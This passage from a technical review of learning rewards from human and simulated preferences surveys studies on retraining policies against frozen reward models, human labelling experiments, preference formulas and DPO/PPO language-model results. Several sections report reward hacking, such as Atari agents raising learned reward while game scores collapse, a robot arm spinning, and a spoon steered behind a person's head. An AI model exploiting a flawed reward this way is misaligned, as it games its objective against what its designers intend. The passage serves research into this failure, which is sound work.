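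They hypothesize that the reward model overfits to the high-reward clips and gives poor guidance to a policy that can't run yet. For example, it might correctly rank different ways of running but give a reward of 0.5 per timestep for wriggling on the spot and 0.3 for a slow walk. This error wouldn't affect the original policy, which already runs. But a new policy starts by wriggling and would get less reward whenever it began to walk.

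The explanation fits the plots, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The experiment changed the mix of clips only by changing the training time, and longer training also makes the policy optimise harder against each version of the reward model. A direct test would keep the 8 million steps and replace some of the late clips with early ones. The result also comes from a single task with an almost linear reward, and from SAC rather than PPO. The ten reward models per setting are a better guide to the sample size than the 50 new policies, because the five policies trained on each reward model share its errors.

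### Grid worlds and an ensemble

The effect didn't clearly appear in a much smaller environment, a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching one corner. More training improved both the original and the new policies at first, then made little difference. The new policies did slightly better than the original ones. After about 400,000 steps, the learned reward moved further from the true one by EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and other differences that don't change the best policy, but the new policies' returns didn't fall. McKinney and colleagues suggest that returns don't decline gradually on such a small grid because the original policy either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores too little to learn anything.

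A larger grid did produce failures. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stay there, so the labels contain little information about the outside room. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The ensemble hardly changed the original policies' returns, so the usual evaluation would not have shown its benefit.

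Averaging helps because training moves a new policy toward the highest score anywhere on the grid. Suppose cells inside the room score 10 and the scores of 200 unlabelled cells outside it are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of those 200 scores is typically about 14, so the new policy leaves the room to reach it. Averaging five networks with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 2.2 and the highest score to typically about 6, so the policy stays inside. The benefit shrinks if the networks make the same error, which is likely when one misleading pattern runs through all the labels. The HalfCheetah runs used a single network, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have prevented their failures.

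### Frozen reward models on Atari

The failures also occur in more complex tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with a form of deep Q-learning that also learns from recorded human play. A simulated labeller supplied 6,800 comparisons per run. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

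Ibarz and colleagues had expected a finished reward model to make learning easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its score from the reward model kept rising while its game score collapsed, so the algorithm was successfully optimising the wrong objective. During ordinary training, a labeller sees such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the game score during ordinary training too, but found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

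The original policy's score can be a poor measure of the reward model's quality. In Private Eye, agents trained with comparisons, demonstrations and some automatic labels averaged 52,000 points, more than the 42,500 that the same algorithm earned when trained on the true reward.

The timing of rewards explains part of the problem. The learned rewards generally matched the game's rewards well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. For instance, a reward model might assign some of the reward for picking up a key to the steps just before it. This does no harm as long as the agent always goes on to take the key, because the total reward is still correct. But a new agent could learn to stay beside the key and collect the reward for approaching it over and over.

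### Accurate on comparisons, bad for training

Held-out accuracy doesn't reliably detect these failures. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on fixed datasets, so there was no original policy to compare with. They began with a policy trained on the true reward and replaced a share of its actions with random ones, at six levels: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. This produced 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. An error-free program labelled all 52,326 possible pairs, and 1,770 pairs from other trajectories served as the test set. New policies then trained on the frozen reward for a million steps, with PPO on the feeding and scratching tasks and SAC on the reaching task. The results are averages over three seeds:

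| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A new policy may earn a low return on the true reward because the learned reward is wrong or because the algorithm failed to optimise it. To tell which, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score a policy trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, this good policy scored 3 and the new, bad policy scored 45, so the reward model was at fault.

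The arm had learned to fold up and spin. Speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. This hardly affected its predictions on the test pairs, but the new policy spun much faster than anything in the data, so even a small weight added a lot of reward. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, and the new policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

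More labels of the same kind didn't reliably help. On the reaching task, going from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% but lowered the new policy's true return from −13 to −43. On the feeding task, the same increase raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. Changing the reward model's inputs sometimes helped more. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the reward model for the reaching task, the policies improved greatly.

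They also tried to keep the policy close to the data by training a classifier to recognise unfamiliar behaviour and subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. This made the policies worse, because they learned to exploit the classifier as well. Penalising unfamiliar behaviour, known as pessimism, has better guarantees in theory, but a practical version can add a new score with its own errors.

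HalfCheetah was largely an exception. With 7,140 pairs, the new policies earned 2,968, against 3,447 for policies trained on the true reward. With 52,326 pairs they earned only 1,237, but the learned reward correctly scored the good policy higher, so Tien and colleagues attribute the low score to the optimiser. McKinney and colleagues don't report this check for their own HalfCheetah runs, and some of their failures could have the same cause. Tien and colleagues got a usable reward from a dataset that ranged evenly from expert to random behaviour, while McKinney and colleagues had trouble with the same robot when the labels came mostly from good running. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways.

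### Retraining tests from 2025 and 2026

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the test on their repaired reward functions, which use comparisons to correct a reward that a person has written. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulations, new policies trained with different random seeds again came close to the best achievable return. When the researchers ran PPO for longer than they had during the repairs, the traffic policies did as well as before and the pandemic policies improved, but the insulin policies eventually deteriorated. The researchers advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the reward less reusable, since a stronger algorithm may find the same errors in fewer steps.

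These reward functions may have passed this test because the written part already gives a new policy some guidance everywhere, or because half of the labelled trajectories came from a separate reference policy. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Zhou and Biyik also trained new policies on finished reward models, and these offline policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. But they learned from the same recorded experience that supplied the comparisons, so they had little chance to discover unfamiliar behaviour that the reward model overrated. The result supports reusing a reward model on a fixed dataset, but it is weak evidence about a new policy that explores for itself.

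### Labels for this policy or for the next one

Comparisons of recent behaviour help the policy being trained while they are collected, but a new policy has to go through all the earlier stages itself. The reward model must therefore rank poor behaviour above failing behaviour, and middling above poor, without overrating anything the new policy might find along the way.

Hu and colleagues found that mixing in older clips lowered the return of the policy in training, but they didn't test how those clips might affect a new policy. Keeping every old label isn't always enough. McKinney and colleagues did this, but their long runs had too few early labels.

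Other mixtures add behaviour from outside the policy. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues paired clips from the first policy with clips of human play and automatically labelled the human clip as better. This added 1,000 pairs without any extra human labelling. It raised scores on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games on which frozen reward models did worst, but lowered them on Breakout, where the human player was weak. Asking people to compare two clips of human play, to cover more of the game, had no effect. All these scores come from the original agents, so they don't show whether the extra pairs made the reward models more reusable.

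Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced half of their comparisons between the current and reference policies with comparisons within the current policy. This slowed early learning on the tomato grid and in the pandemic simulation, and it lowered returns later in training in the insulin simulation. The mixture eventually performed better on the pandemic task, perhaps because finer distinctions within the policy's own behaviour become more useful once the policy has improved.

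Tien and colleagues came closest to combining broad and recent data. They started with their varied dataset. Then, 50 times, they added ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled all pairs that involved them, and updated both networks. The reward models still predicted comparisons well, but the policies still did badly. It is unclear why this failed when fresh labels had kept Atari agents from exploiting their rewards. Brief updates may not remove a wrong pattern that the reward network has already learned. Random mistakes also don't cover every kind of bad behaviour. An arm that moves at random will rarely spin at full speed, but a policy that earns reward for spinning will do so all the time.

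A designer who plans to reuse the reward model could save copies of the policy during training and hold back some of the labels until training ends. Of 2,000 labels, for example, 1,600 could go to recent behaviour while the policy learns. The other 400 could go to clips from the saved copies and from new policies trained on the frozen reward, especially any that score well but behave badly. The original policy would have a fifth fewer labels to learn from, but they would all cover its recent behaviour.

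## Experiments with human labellers

Nearly all the evidence so far on clip selection, timing and retraining comes from simulated labellers. Christiano and colleagues tested their complete 2017 method with people, but they used simulated labellers whenever they removed part of it, for example by choosing queries at random or collecting every label at the start. Their human experiments therefore show how well people can replace the simulated labeller, but not whether a sampling decision matters more or less when people provide the labels.

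### The 2017 runs

People made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimate that five hours of labelling costs about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari run costs about $25.

On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective. At the lower end, 700 human labels did about as well as 350 simulated ones. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often gave results comparable to 3,300 simulated ones. Label counts from simulated experiments are therefore a usable guide to how many human labels similar tasks would need, if one allows for up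 to twice as many.

The Atari gap has three suspected causes, which the experiments don't separate: labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors on the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling, which can concentrate the labels in narrow parts of the state space. The written instructions left some room for contractors to disagree. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right and, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. One contractor might treat a 5% difference in distance as a tie and decide by height, while another decides by distance.

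Each task had only one run with human labels, against five simulated runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. That is a serious limit. In the Quadruped experiments by Hu and colleagues, runs with identical settings differed so much that a single one could have made either method look poor or excellent. A single run also can't separate the skill of its labellers from the luck of its random seed. The general pattern is more trustworthy than any one result, because it comes from fifteen tasks. (An author labelled two of them, Reacher and Cheetah, and may have been a better labeller than a contractor who didn't know the algorithm.)

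The authors also used the method for its real purpose, teaching behaviour that has no reward function. The Hopper robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 of the authors' own answers, given in under an hour. The Cheetah robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and an agent in the racing game Enduro used about 1,300 to learn to stay level with other cars. These tasks have no true return, so the evidence is that the behaviour looks right in the videos.

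### Ant, Enduro and Qbert

On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers trained a significantly better policy than simulated ones. The contractors were told to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The result may reflect the instructions as much as the use of people, since a program that followed the same rule might have done equally well.

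Human judgement helped more clearly in Enduro. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so most early clips contain no reward and the program can only label them ties. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, which gave the policy something to improve before it had ever passed one. The policy ended up outperforming A3C, the standard algorithm trained on the game's own score.

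In Qbert, the player jumps between blocks to change their colour. With simulated labels, the policy eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, but with human labels it never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and difficult to evaluate. This did not affect the simulated labels, because a program produced them by adding up the hidden rewards.

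### How long a clip should be

Longer clips can take people more effort to judge, though not a program. Christiano and colleagues found that very short clips saved little time because people needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly linearly with clip length. Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. The researchers therefore tried to choose the shortest length at which judging time had become linear, and used clips of 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

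A made-up example shows why this is a sensible rule. Suppose any comparison of clips up to 1.5 seconds long takes 4 seconds, and after that the time grows in proportion to the length:

| Clip length | Time per answer | Information per answer | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 seconds | 4 seconds | 1.0 | 15 |
| 1.5 seconds | 4 seconds | 1.6 | 24 |
| 3 seconds | 8 seconds | 2.4 | 18 |

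Shortening a clip below 1.5 seconds loses information without saving the labeller any time. Beyond 1.5 seconds, doubling the clip's length doubles the labelling time but less than doubles the information. The best length is therefore 1.5 seconds, or somewhat longer if labellers still spend a fixed amount of time getting oriented on long clips.

The right clip length probably also depends on the task. All seven Atari games used 1.7-second clips, and if the suspicion about Qbert is correct, that game needed longer ones. Nobody reran Qbert with longer clips, so this remains a guess. In the simulated experiments, single frames did much worse than clips. The gap is probably larger with human labellers, because a person can rarely tell from one frame what is going on.

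### Pairs that are informative but hard to judge

Pairs with even odds carry the most information under the Bradley–Terry formula, but people often find them the hardest to judge. The extra labelling time and the discarded "can't tell" answers can outweigh the added information.

Suppose people would pick the better clip in an ordinary pair 80% of the time and need 4 seconds to do it. Each answer carries 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 units of information, or 2.4 units per minute. If the differences in features are equally large but people would pick each clip half the time, an answer carries 0.25 units. But if that pair takes 6 seconds and one answer in five is "can't tell", the rate is only 2.0 units per minute, so the ordinary pair is a better use of the labeller's time even though it is less informative.

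A person may be certain about a comparison even when the reward model is not. For instance, reward models trained without any examples of falls may make different predictions about a fall that anyone could judge at once. Problems arise when the reward model and the person have different information. In the pendulum task, the reward model receives the pendulum's position as numbers, while the labeller watches a video in which the pendulum sometimes leaves the screen. The instructions told contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers for this reason. Because the method discards those answers, they provide no training data about off-screen positions, and the reward models' predictions for these positions may continue to differ. The selection rule could then keep choosing comparisons that labellers can't judge.

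The 2017 experiments with people all used disagreement-based selection, so they provide no comparison with random queries. In Zhou and Biyik's crowd test, no selection method beat random queries. This is discouraging, although the test measured how accurately answers were predicted rather than the return of a policy. The gains from clever selection in simulated experiments are among the findings least likely to carry over to people.

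### Total reward or good decisions

Simulated labellers usually prefer the clip with more reward in it, and the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people do much the same, with some noise. With R(A) for the total reward in clip A, it is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were, given the situation. They measure this by regret:

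regret(A) = sum over the steps of A of [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

V\*(s) is the reward that an ideal policy would collect from state s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the reward if the agent takes action a first and acts ideally afterwards. The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is zero for a best possible action and positive for any other. If the environment contains no chance events, the regret of clip A is V\*(start) − [R(A) + V\*(end)], so it depends on both the reward in the clip, R(A), and the change in V\* from start to end.

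Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps. The agent moves towards the goal in clip A and away from it in clip B. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and that of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret formula gives A a 98% chance. The two formulas can also favour different clips. If one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape, the summed-reward formula favours the first because only the second car has lost points so far. The regret formula favours the second because the driving is better.

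To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid to a destination, picking up coins and avoiding roadblocks and sheep. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 50 participants and 1,812 answers remained. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, while always guessing 50% would give 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57% and 54% for a person's actual answer. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. In a more direct check, the researchers held the difference in total reward fixed and found that the change in the van's prospects still influenced people's choices.

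The effect on the policy depended on the number of labels. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret formula led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward formula. With about 180 or more, both always did, though regret usually did slightly better. The summed-reward formula did extremely badly without a fix for the reward's undetermined constant, which matters because the game ends at the destination. The researchers also collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve this formula's results, and without that batch its policies were worse than random movement. These results come from one small grid in which value iteration, an exact planning method, computed the policy, so they don't show how large the difference would be with PPO and a neural reward model.

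The main human evidence for the summed-reward formula is indirect. The 2017 method used it and produced good policies, but that doesn't prove that people add up rewards. Both formulas add one number per step, so if people answer by regret, a reward model trained in the usual way learns each action's advantage relative to the best action available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when training treats this advantage as a reward. In the example above, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, whereas the true reward is −1 for both. A policy that always picks the step with the higher advantage takes the shortest route, and it gets useful guidance at every step. The labellers' preference for progress in Enduro fits this account.

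Regret requires people to know what an ideal policy would do, which is a lot to ask in an unfamiliar environment. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, an algorithm that trains a policy directly on comparisons of clips without a reward model, propose something in between. They assume that a person compares

value(A) = reward in A before its last step + γ^(L−1) × Q̂(last step of A)

where L is the clip's length, γ discounts later rewards (including those in the first term), and Q̂ is the person's imperfect estimate of what the policy on screen will earn from the last step onwards. The labeller needs to guess only how this policy would carry on. But unlike regret, the formula doesn't subtract the value of the starting position, so a clip gets credit for a lucky start. In the goal example with no discounting, and with a labeller who expects the agent to head straight for the goal after the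 clip, the three formulas give these chances of preferring A:

| Pair | Summed reward | Regret | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start 5 steps away; A approaches, B retreats | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| A starts 10 steps away and approaches; B starts 2 away and retreats | 50% | 98% | 2% |

The second row matters for the 2017 method, whose clips usually start from different situations. Assmus and colleagues tested their algorithm only with simulated preferences, so it isn't known whether people judge such pairs this way.

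Their formula also gives a reason to vary the clip length with the budget. If labellers view N timesteps in total, the error in estimating the policy's value from clips is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

1/(1 − γ) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where ν is the largest mistake that a person makes about the future. Long clips reduce the effect of that mistake but leave fewer clips to average over. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.05 and ν at 5, a budget of 100,000 timesteps gives a bound of 6.2 for 5-step clips and 9.3 for 200-step clips. With a million timesteps, the order reverses, to 5.2 and 3.4. In simulated HalfCheetah runs, the best length likewise rose with the budget. The calculation counts timesteps rather than seconds, however, so it leaves out the time that people need to understand a short clip.

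The choice between regret and summed reward matters less when both samples start from the same state and run to the end. If there are also no chance events, the two formulas give identical predictions. Whole responses to the same prompt are close to this case, so the dispute mostly concerns robots, games and longer interactions.

### Changing the question

Instead of looking for the formula that fits people best, a designer can try to make people fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the delivery game's labelling task. Some saw each clip's total reward or regret on screen. Others learned to calculate it beforehand, and others only read a differently worded question. Control groups got none of these. The results were:

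| Change | People in group | Answers closer to the intended formula? | Better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward on screen | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Regret on screen | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in total reward | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training in regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in total reward, then a new game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in regret, then a new game | 10 | No | Yes |
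| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 | No clear change | Yes |

Showing the numbers on screen is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that the labels are meant to help learn. Training labellers and changing the wording of the question are practical. The researchers conclude that every kind of training improved the learned reward, but in their own results, training people in total reward made the policies worse when those people labelled the same game. They attribute this to the summed-reward formula, which can't uniquely identify the reward function even when labellers follow the formula more closely.

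The researchers suspect that fatigue explains why training in regret didn't carry over to a new game. Participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules, and they reported more trouble concentrating than the group that had learned to add up rewards. There was also less to gain from training, because untrained people already followed regret fairly closely, and more closely than people trained in total reward followed total reward. Asking labellers to calculate may therefore be a mistake when their intuition already gives the desired kind of answer. Each participant in the training experiments labelled only 50 pairs, whereas the 2017 contractors compared several hundred to several thousand per task, so the results don't show how judgement changes over a long labelling job.

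Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleports, ten people answered the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to draw attention to where the van would end up. Their answers moved significantly towards regret instead. The 2017 instructions told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip. This resembles the question about immediate outcomes, so those contractors may have followed the summed-reward formula more closely than participants in the delivery game did.

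The groups of nine or ten people are too small to support firm conclusions about wording. The significance tests compare individual answers, but 50 answers from one person aren't independent. The judgements about better policies come from learning curves without a significance test. But within each of the training and wording experiments, every group labelled the same pairs, so neither the policy sampled nor the selection rule can explain the differences between groups. A developer who compares two sampling methods with human labellers should likewise keep the instructions and the question identical. Otherwise, the effect of changing them could be mistaken for an effect of the clips.

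## Experiments on language models

When there is no hidden reward to score against, experimenters usually measure a language model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a reference model's. In the 2026 experiments below, other models both label the training comparisons and judge the responses for the win rates. The judge may therefore make the same errors as the model that labeled the training data.

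Many of these experiments train with DPO rather than PPO. DPO treats the policy itself as the reward model, giving response y the implicit reward

β × log( probability of y under the policy / probability of y under the starting model )

and puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset, so if those are out of date, the policy trains on text it no longer writes. PPO always trains on the policy's own latest text, and old comparisons affect it only through errors in the reward model. Fresh responses should therefore help DPO more than PPO, though a pattern that misleads one may well mislead the other.

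### Fresh responses or a fixed batch

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had people label responses and trained the policy with PPO. Their best summarisation results needed labels collected during training, but this was difficult enough in practice that they recommended collecting labels in batches as a compromise.

The 2026 coverage paper by Kim and colleagues tests this with DPO on general chat as well as on summarisation. The policy is Llama 3 8B Instruct, and a published reward model, ArmoRM, does the labelling. One run makes three passes over a fixed batch of responses. The other writes new responses for each of three rounds. A GPT-4 Turbo model provides the rival responses, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers:

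| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Fixed batch, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| Fresh responses, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Fresh responses, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| Fresh responses, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |

The run with fresh responses finished four points ahead on the length-controlled measure, but it also received about three times as many labels, the same problem as in the summarisation test. The run with the fixed batch did slightly better on two other benchmarks, scoring 57.2 against 55.5 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 65.6 against 64.5 on ARC (science questions).

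More rounds can also do harm if each one starts from the wrong reference point. Kim and colleagues show this with REBEL, an algorithm that fits the policy's log-probabilities to differences in reward-model scores. It measures each round's change from the previous round's policy, so the changes accumulate. After K perfectly solved rounds, the policy is proportional to

starting policy × exp( K × score / γ )

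where γ sets the strength of the penalty for change. Suppose two responses start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and γ is 1. The better response is 2.7 times as likely after one round and 148 times as likely after five. REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts what the policy has already learned from the score was still improving at 44.1%. The difference is small, but the same arithmetic applies to PPO if the designer moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy after every batch.

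### Updating the reward model without new labels

Two methods from 2026 sample fresh responses from the policy without having anyone label them. Both mainly use RLOO and GRPO, optimisers that are much closer to PPO than DPO is. These compare each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, instead of using a value function as PPO does.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the reward model scores a group of responses and then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as if a labeller had preferred the first. Only a small scoring component changes. It also reads the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that the policy computes while processing the text. With RLOO, the results were:

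| Reward model | Chat, length-controlled win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Fixed, with extra training on labelled pairs beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring head updated on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Full method, with hidden states | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The third row comes closest to testing the effect of fresh responses alone. These improved results on chat but made them considerably worse on summaries. A reward model that ranks its own training pairs can become more confident, but no label ever contradicts its ranking. If it overrates long answers, it will tend to rank the longer response in a pair higher, and training on that label will make it favour length even more. A human labeller could counter this bias by choosing the shorter response.

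Huang and colleagues argue that the full method does better because the hidden states add information. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat win rate fell to 25.4%, lower than with a fixed reward model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to make the reward model's grades safer to learn from. Their method, SAVE, adds a part to the reward model that predicts the average score for each prompt. Training then raises the scores of responses above that average, lowers the scores of those below it, and skips responses too close to it. The reward model's average accuracy over six benchmarks rose modestly, from 76.0 to 77.3, when the responses came from a 4-billion-parameter policy that was being trained. With the policy frozen, the average was 76.5. The changing policy therefore accounts for most of the gain, but about two-thirds of the difference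 between the changing and frozen policies comes from a single benchmark, JudgeBench.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the relearning test with GRPO as the optimiser. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate was 51.7% with the original reward model, 53.3% when the policy and reward model were trained together, and 54.2% when a new policy was trained on the finished reward model. On HalfCheetah, however, longer reward learning made new policies perform worse. The difference could be because a new language-model policy starts from a competent model rather than random weights, so the reward model doesn't have to guide it through early learning.

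The paper describes these policy gains as consistent, but its table shows that training both together lowered the 3-billion-parameter policy's raw win rate from 24.4% to 21.6%. Wang and colleagues also reran the hidden-state method with GRPO on the same policy and found a length-controlled gain of 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 in the original paper. The two papers use different reward models and judges, so calling this a failed replication would be too strong, but the size of the gain evidently depends on the set-up.

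### Two opposite results on choosing pairs

Two papers from spring 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) finds that it gives little or no benefit over choosing pairs at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) reports equal or better results with one-sixth of the data. Both train mainly with DPO.

In the first paper, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt. The active rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy's probability is spread most widely over possible responses, and then picks the pairs of responses whose implicit rewards differ most. A judge labels these pairs, a DPO update follows, and the cycle repeats for 625 steps. The policies have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and each condition has three runs.

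The tables contain 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. Random selection has the higher average win rate in 17 of them and active selection in 10, although many of the gaps are too small to establish with three runs. Random selection has the higher rate in all six combinations judged by GPT-5 models. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra time is a serious drawback when a program supplies the labels. It would hardly matter if people had to read and compare dozens of responses in each cycle, but active selection would still need to produce better results to justify it.

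Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might prevent collapses. On the harmlessness task with the Gemma-2B policy, random selection lowered average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The 9.6-point drop has a standard deviation of 15.9, about what one disastrous run and two normal ones would produce. But active selection also had collapses on the instruction-following task, where it lowered a Llama policy's accuracy by 9.4 points while random selection raised it by 1.1. Three runs are too few to tell which method causes fewer collapses.

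The second paper instead takes its responses from 30 open-weight models in 12 families, which each answer the same set of about 60,000 prompts. For each answer, an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model predicts a score and the uncertainty of that score. A selection rule picks two answers to each prompt, a large language model grades them for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the ensemble learns from the result. After all the prompts have been processed, DPO trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the finished dataset.

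The two most successful rules are designed to pair answers that differ widely in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws two sets of plausible scores from the ensemble and pairs the answer that scores highest in one set with the answer that scores lowest in the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap under the ensemble's estimates. DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random pairs.

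| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | Several from the current policy | One from each of 30 other models |
| Basis for selection | The policy's own entropy and implicit rewards | A separate reward ensemble, updated on the labels |
| Random baseline | Two of the policy's latest responses | Answers from two random models |
| Budget | The same for both rules | Subsets of up to 60,000 pairs |
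| Labels | One of three reward models, or a GPT-5 model | One large language model |
| Evaluation | Win rate by the judge that gave the labels, plus seven benchmarks | Four benchmarks, one of them a win rate |

The candidate pool is a more likely explanation for the different results than the treatment of near-ties, since both successful and unsuccessful rules favour large predicted gaps. Suppose the scores in each pool follow a bell curve. If 30 models' answers have scores with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best and worst instead of a random pair raises the average gap from 1.1 to 4.1, and the Bradley–Terry chance of preferring the better answer from 76% to 98%. If one policy writes eight answers whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, even a perfect selector only raises the average gap from 0.34 to 0.85, and the chance from 58% to 70%.

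The quality of the predictions may also matter. In the second paper, the ensemble improves with every batch of labels. In the first, the rule relies on the policy's implicit rewards. These are close to zero for every response at the start of training, because the policy still matches its starting model, so early selections must be close to arbitrary. The random baselines also differ in strength, since two recent responses from the policy are already the kind of pair that on-policy training requires.

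The choice of judge probably explains less. The first paper found its result with both weak and strong judges, but the same judges also supplied its labels and measured success. The second paper relies less on win rates. Only one of its four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, is a win rate, though it accounts for more than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs.

Neither paper shows that active selection would help PPO. The claim about one-sixth of the data concerns DPO. For reward models trained on the same pairs, Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 samples to match the original 60,000-prompt dataset, which saves a third of the labels. The advantage of active selection also depends on which algorithm is used in place of DPO. Random pairs did much better with IPO and SimPO, two relatives of DPO, than with DPO, but only when the datasets were large.

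### The quality gap within a pair

Every rule in the second paper used the same prompts and the same pool, so the comparison shows how the kind of pair affects the results. The gains below are over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in it as noise. The last column gives the gain in reward-model accuracy on RewardBench 2, where they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

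| Pair | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two answers that are probably among the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| The most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| The best of four and one of the other three | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| The best and worst of all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large Qwen 3 model's answer and a small one's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

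Pairing two strong answers did worse than pairing two at random, even though the preferred answer in a strong pair is excellent, so a good winner isn't enough for DPO if the loser is nearly as good. DRTS and DeltaUCB also kept high-quality winners but matched them with much weaker losers. None of the rules paired a mediocre answer with a terrible one, so we can't tell from the table how far a large quality gap would make up for a poor winner.

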